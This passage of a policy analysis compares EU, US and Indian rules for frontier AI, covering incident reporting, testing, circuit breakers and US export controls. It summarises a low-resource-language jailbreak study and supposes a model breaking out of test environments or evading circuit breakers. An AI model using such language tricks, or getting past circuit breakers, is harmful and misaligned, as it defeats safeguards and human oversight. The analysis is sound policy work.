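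Suppose someone uses a frontier model to shut down part of Maharashtra's power grid. India requires the grid operator to tell CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, within six hours. But the operator would know only what happened to its own computers, while the developer would have the record of what the attacker asked and why the safeguards failed. If the developer reports the incident under the AI Act, the report goes to the AI Office in Brussels, which must protect trade secrets and has no duty to share the report with the Indian government.

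Language is another gap, because a model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language in which it had less safety training. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 answered 79% of them in at least one of these languages, compared with about 1% in English. Today's models are probably much better at refusing such requests, but a European regulator still has little reason to ask for tests in Odia or Santali, which millions of Indians speak.

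Developers also have to know what to test for. An evaluator in London would recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, but could miss a rumour that would start a riot in Uttar Pradesh. Only people who know the region can write a good test for such rumours.

Finally, the AI Act gives Indian authorities no powers. CERT-In cannot demand a model's weights, question its developer or order a recall. A European recall would benefit India only if the developer withdrew the model everywhere, which an order covering the European market would not require. The Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill until August 2026, and India, with a far smaller market, is unlikely to get more cooperation through voluntary requests.

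### India's own proposals

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 cover the risk of loss of control. MeitY's committee wrote that people should "as far as possible, have final control over AI systems". It recommended human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it exceeds set limits.

A circuit breaker suits software that acts too quickly for a person to approve each step. But someone has to decide what should trigger it, and a model that can break out of a test environment might also get around the circuit breaker. The European Code would make a developer test for this and report the results, while the Guidelines leave both to the developer's judgement.

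The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is the body best placed to do such testing in India. It works through a network of universities and other partners. The committee gave it the tasks of research, safety testing and drafting standards, and left enforcement to the regulators of each sector. That division makes sense for AI in banks, because the Reserve Bank can act on what the institute finds, but frontier models have no sectoral regulator. If the institute found that a new model could help someone attack the power grid, it could warn the government and the developer, but it could not delay the release.

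At the New Delhi summit, leading foreign developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam voluntarily committed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effect on jobs, and to improve their tests in different languages and cultural settings. India had asked for the second commitment, which addresses the language gap and which the EU had no particular reason to seek. Neither commitment limits how dangerous a model may be. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the EU, also endorsed a non-binding declaration at the summit.

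On 23 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, called on the countries with the world's top three or four AI sectors to agree shared principles for evaluating AI, EconoTimes reported. He also said human oversight should extend across all AI systems. He evidently expects India to be one of those countries, and a Stanford University ranking put it third in 2025, behind the United States and China. His proposal would therefore give India a part in writing the principles, which it would not get by copying the EU's AI Act. A group of four might well include no EU member state, although the EU has the most detailed binding rules on evaluation.

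Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, after the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November. India belongs to the G20 and the UN, so the two efforts could meet there.

### The American alternative

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, but two large states have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state,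 or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

California lets each developer choose its own tests. Its penalties are also much lower, at no more than $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a developer with a turnover of $100 billion would be $3 billion. But California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which the EU does not clearly require. The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in is about such a model.

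New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. These laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome.

The US federal government has begun to control access to frontier models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order creates no licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.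 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

Under a published rule, a developer knows what it has to do to sell its model. Under the American arrangement, a developer can comply fully with the order and still not know whether the government will let it release the model. The permission rule that India tried in March 2024 left developers similarly unsure. That rule had no clear legal basis, whereas the Commerce Department could use existing export controls.

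### Why the American limits impressed New Delhi

S. Krishnan of the IT ministry spoke to the broadcaster NDTV Profit less than three weeks after Anthropic's models returned. According to Prokerala's report, he said the United States had been the "loudest voice against AI regulation" and cited its new limits on frontier models as proof that opinion had changed.

His point has some force because the United States had nothing to gain from admitting that AI was dangerous. The EU regulates many technologies early, so a European AI law is weak evidence of how serious the risks are. The US government, by contrast, had spent eighteen months attacking such laws, and American companies lose sales when a model is withdrawn, so it presumably acted because something had alarmed it.

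The change also made an Indian law politically safer. Indian opponents of regulation had long been able to cite the United States as proof that a country could lead in AI without it. American trade negotiators will find it harder to object to Indian limits on frontier models while the United States imposes its own.

But the American measures support export controls, which restrict who may use a model, rather than rules like the AI Act's, which are meant to make a model safer for everyone who uses it. India could easily be among the countries denied access. Indian officials could conclude from June's events that the country needs safety rules, or that it needs its own models. The government seems to have drawn both conclusions, since it is planning a law and considering whether to steer critical sectors towards Indian models.

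Krishnan said that India had exchanged notes on regulation with the EU and with Pax Silica, an American-led group that discusses AI infrastructure and access to computing. According to Prokerala, the government wants a framework that deals with frontier models and leaves startups room to grow, and it does not intend to copy either the AI Act or the lighter approach the United States took at first. A high computing threshold would do both, since Sarvam's training compute is far below 10²⁵ operations.

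### Where the three may converge

| | EU | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ in California | None |
| Testing | Required, including adversarial tests | California: developers follow the framework they publish | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | To the AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days or 24 hours in California; 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Voluntary for AI failures; six hours for cybersecurity incidents |
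| Access before release | No approval needed, but signatories send a report | Voluntary federal access for up to 30 days; export controls used once | None since March 2024 |
| Security | Required for the model and its infrastructure | California: developers publish how they protect their weights | General cybersecurity rules |
| Publication | Summary of training data; safety reports mostly confidential | California: frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Voluntary transparency reports |

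Security is the safety requirement most likely to converge across countries, and developers will drive this because each model has only one set of weights to protect. India does not need a law for this unless an Indian company trains a model worth stealing, or a foreign developer keeps copies of its weights in Indian data centres that it does not fully control.

Testing should converge almost as far. A developer that has tested a model for the AI Office can use the same results in California, and it sells the tested model in India. India's AI Safety Institute can add tests in Indian languages, and the New Delhi commitments are its best argument for getting developers to cooperate. Shared principles of the kind Vaishnaw proposed would help, because governments that agree on how to evaluate a model can accept each other's results. India would benefit from most of the testing without passing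 a law, but it could not make a reluctant developer take part.

Whether developers report incidents to India as they do to the EU and California depends on the Indian government. Developers already have to collect the facts for EU and California regulators, so sending India a copy would take very little extra work. They may prefer not to, because each report can lead to questions or a lawsuit. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, already requires organizations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and India could extend that rule to incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. The resulting requirement would be based more on Indian cybersecurity practice than on the AI Act.

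A common threshold is less likely, because the EU is under pressure to change its threshold and California chose a different one. It is also less important, because any figure between the two would cover the leading American models and exclude every Indian one. India might do better to define frontier models by what they can do, if it can find evaluators who can measure that.

The EU and the United States increasingly differ on whether governments should have access to models before release. The EU lets developers sell first and enforces safety requirements afterwards through inspections and fines, while the US government wants to see models before anyone else does. India's short-lived permission rule suggests that its officials are closer to the American view. But they could not expect American developers to give India a model that the US government had not yet cleared. India's best chance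 of early access is an agreement with the United States, which would probably require a concession in the trade talks.

India may gain more from California's publication rules than from the EU's. Most of what developers tell the EU's AI Office stays confidential, and the Code asks them to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to reduce risk. California requires large developers to post their frameworks and risk summaries on their websites, where officials at India's AI Safety Institute can read them.
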